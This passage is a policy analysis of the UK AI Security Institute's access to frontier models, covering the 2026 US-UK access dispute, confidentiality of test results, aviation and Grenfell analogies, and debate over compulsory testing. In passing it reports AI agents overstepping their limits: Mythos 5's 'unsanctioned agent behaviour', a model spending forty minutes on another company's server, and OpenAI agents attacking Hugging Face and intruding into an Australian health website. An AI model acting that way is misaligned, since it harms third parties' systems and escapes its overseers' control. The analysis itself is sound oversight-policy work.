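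AISI's publication record is a partial test of whether developers' cooperation depends on confidentiality. AISI has published results for named models since late 2024, and the same companies have kept sending it new models. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI was then the only government body outside the United States that had the model for safety testing, so early access and quick publication are evidently compatible.

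But AISI published all of this under agreements that outsiders haven't read, and the developers may have approved every word. The record shows that they tolerate publication they have accepted. There is no known case of AISI publishing over their objections, so the record doesn't show how they would respond.

### The access dispute of 2026

The dispute began in early June, when a US executive order invited developers to give the government a preview of their strongest models before any other trusted partner saw them. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the preview is voluntary and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

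On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, complains that the department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow way round the safeguards, and settled the matter with the company out of public view. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* said that Fable 5 would return worldwide, but Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations while the company discussed wider access with the government.

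Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" but did not explain why that excluded AISI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but did not receive 5.1 either.

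AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in his letter to MPs. He wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan. An unnamed American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Business Standard). Publicly, the British government said only that AISI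 was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

In October the White House changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, according to a Telegraph report repeated in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reports had not named Google among the companies the White House asked to hold back, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed giving access. Narayan told reporters he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, and added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

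| Event | Who has confirmed it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, who acknowledged it in his letter to MPs | Anthropic's reason, and whether AISI has had the model since |
| The White House asked two companies to withhold models | Unnamed American and British officials, through the press | When it asked, and whether OpenAI complied |
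| The White House reversed the request | Nobody by name, though Narayan referred to "conversations" and their outcome | Whether Britain promised anything in return |
| AISI resumed testing the latest models | Narayan, on the record | Which models, apart from Gemini 4 Argon |

The first two rows may describe the same event. Mint reported that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", which would explain Mythos 5.1 if the White House made the request before September. No published report gives the date of the request.

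### Whether confidentiality played a part

Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI after AISI's August report covered what ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous model, Mythos 5. The timing suggests a possible link, but no one involved has publicly blamed AISI's publications.

The other facts point away from retaliation. The same report criticised OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI still let AISI test Astra before its release in early September. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so it wasn't singling out AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had just reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic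 would hardly have done that if it mainly feared criticism.

Washington's stated objection was to a foreign body having the model first, so AISI couldn't have answered it by promising to publish less.

The one way publication might have mattered is that the White House, which had stopped its own testers from publishing, might have disliked British testers publishing findings about American models. In June, American officials told CAISI, the US testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still publishing nothing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Any White House objection to British publication is speculation, and AISI's publication of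 results for Astra in September did not prevent the reversal in October.

CAISI's case is also weak evidence that developers don't value confidentiality above all else. If they did, they should have welcomed the end of CAISI's reports. Instead, OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and that they should preserve its power, and by August it was asking policymakers to give the centre more money. But OpenAI may have wanted to keep a civilian tester because it feared slower approvals from security agencies, and may not have cared whether the reports came out.

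The US government's power seems to explain the dispute better than confidentiality does. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the US government must approve the partners who receive the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources say otherwise. Britain had offered confidentiality for three years and still lost access when the US government objected.

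### Aviation reports and the Grenfell Tower tests

Aviation provides the best evidence that confidentiality produces candour. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped, but United warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator opened a reporting scheme the next year, and NASA took it over in 1976. NASA keeps reporters' identities secret and publishes many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

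A Danish law passed in 2001 required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment if they did, and made it an offence for the officials who handled the reports to reveal them. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg's account, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. That rise is far too large to be chance, but this is one country that changed several rules at once, so the figure can't separate the effect of confidentiality from the effects of immunity and the duty to report. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, either.

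The Danish law made reporting both compulsory and confidential, which people debating AISI tend to treat as impossible. It is a good model for reports like item 6, the forty minutes that M spent on another company's server. It is a much less useful model for test scores, because confidentiality protects the career of a controller who reports his own mistake, but keeping M's score secret helps its developer sell the product.

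The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people on 14 June 2017, shows the harm that secrecy about test results can do. The public inquiry could compel witnesses and documents. Its Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, found that Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had deliberately concealed from the market how dangerous they were when folded into the shape used at Grenfell. Arconic had known of very poor results from its own tests since the mid-2000s.

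The inquiry also examined Celotex, which made most of the insulation. One of its test walls failed in early 2014. Celotex passed a second test that May after adding fire-resisting boards near the temperature sensors, and the test report didn't mention the boards. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the test, was complicit. In 2001, panels with the same kind of plastic core burned violently in a test commissioned by the government, which neither published the result nor warned the industry.

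BRE was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. It then needed manufacturers' business, and the inquiry concluded that its wish to accommodate existing customers had damaged the integrity of its work. The comparison with AISI is imperfect because AISI does not charge developers for tests. But AISI needs access as much as BRE needed fees, and only developers can provide it.

The Grenfell inquiry investigated one disaster and had no comparison with buildings whose designers had seen the full results. It also blamed the architects, the contractors and the landlord, some of whom might have ignored a published result. Manufacturers lied as well as withholding results, and a publication rule doesn't stop lying. Cladding results, unlike M's attack log, were safe for anyone to read. The inquiry's evidence therefore supports publishing totals and failures, but doesn't support publishing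 methods.

The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator a product's full testing history, and that certificates include the results that support them. The history matters because a single figure doesn't show whether there were earlier attempts. M's 22 out of 50 might be the developer's only result or the most favourable of four.

### Who wants what

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, brought together people from industry, universities and campaign groups to write *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The paper recommended that Parliament make AISI an independent statutory body but not a regulator, because regulating would undermine its trusted position with industry. But it also proposed a mandate for AISI to share relevant information with regulators and the public, for defined purposes and with respect for trade secrets.

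Keegan McBride, who directs the institute's science, technology and AI policy, was much more pessimistic about AISI in September 2026. He wrote on LinkedIn that any British AI strategy relying on it for more than two more years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, neither confidentiality nor a new Act would secure access for long.

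The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of technology on society, argued in 2024, drawing on experience of voluntary testing, that AISI and regulators need legal powers to obtain models and information about them, and to block unsafe releases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants its proposed regulator to be able to compel developers. Chi Onwurah's committee has asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

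techUK, the technology industry's trade association, has broadly supported leaving AI to existing regulators and has favoured narrow legislation if there must be any. Its members include companies that use frontier models as well as companies that build them. A bank that belongs to the first group might like to know AISI's score for M, so a trade association can't speak for every member on this question.

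Developers have said little about AISI's right to publish. Their memoranda with the government don't cover it, and no developer appears to have said publicly that it would withdraw if AISI published without consent. The reasons Anthropic gave MPs for the redactions in METR's report don't amount to a threat to stop cooperating. Any such threat would presumably be made in private, which is one reason to publish the testing agreements.

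When AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, campaigners mostly objected to the voluntary arrangement itself. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for the rights of artists and writers, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

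### What compulsion would change

If the law required M's developer to provide the model, AISI or a regulator would no longer need to promise confidentiality to get access. It could publish what its Act allowed, and the developer couldn't respond by withholding its next model. Officials would also find it easier to refuse a developer's requests to soften a report.

But the developer's lawyers would read the law closely and supply only what it required. If it required only "access to the model", they might provide the version that customers get, with the filters on, and AISI's testers might never reach 37. At present AISI can ask for the filters to be removed, and can telephone an engineer when something behaves oddly. Parliament could require developers to remove the filters without much trouble, but it can't easily compel an engineer to be helpful.

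RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, which supports the idea that legal powers reduce goodwill. But it gives no example, and it wrote in June, before the Commission could enforce its powers. Against this idea, California and the EU already require developers to disclose information about their models, and the leading companies still do business in both places. The companies control most of what they publish, however, so this shows only that they will tolerate a publication rule that leaves the wording to them.

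A British power to compel access would probably not have obtained Mythos 5.1, because British regulators normally get their leverage from a company's sales in Britain and Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. If the US government ordered an American company to withhold a model, the company would obey that order over a British demand for access. The order of 12 June showed how quickly such a conflict could arise. Compulsion would help in the more ordinary case of a developer that wants British customers and faces no objection from its own government, but would rather not be tested.

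A legal requirement might even help a willing developer, which could tell its investors and rivals that it had no choice. Developers would also still have reasons to give more than the minimum, because AISI can design tests with classified knowledge that no company has, and it tells developers about weaknesses before attackers find them. Those benefits don't depend on keeping the total secret.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement does not mention any limits on how officials may use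 what companies disclose in incident reports. Denmark's controllers had that protection when their reports multiplied. The Australian government may still add protections, since a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health website, published the same day as the announcement, recommended exploring them for people who report incidents and near misses.
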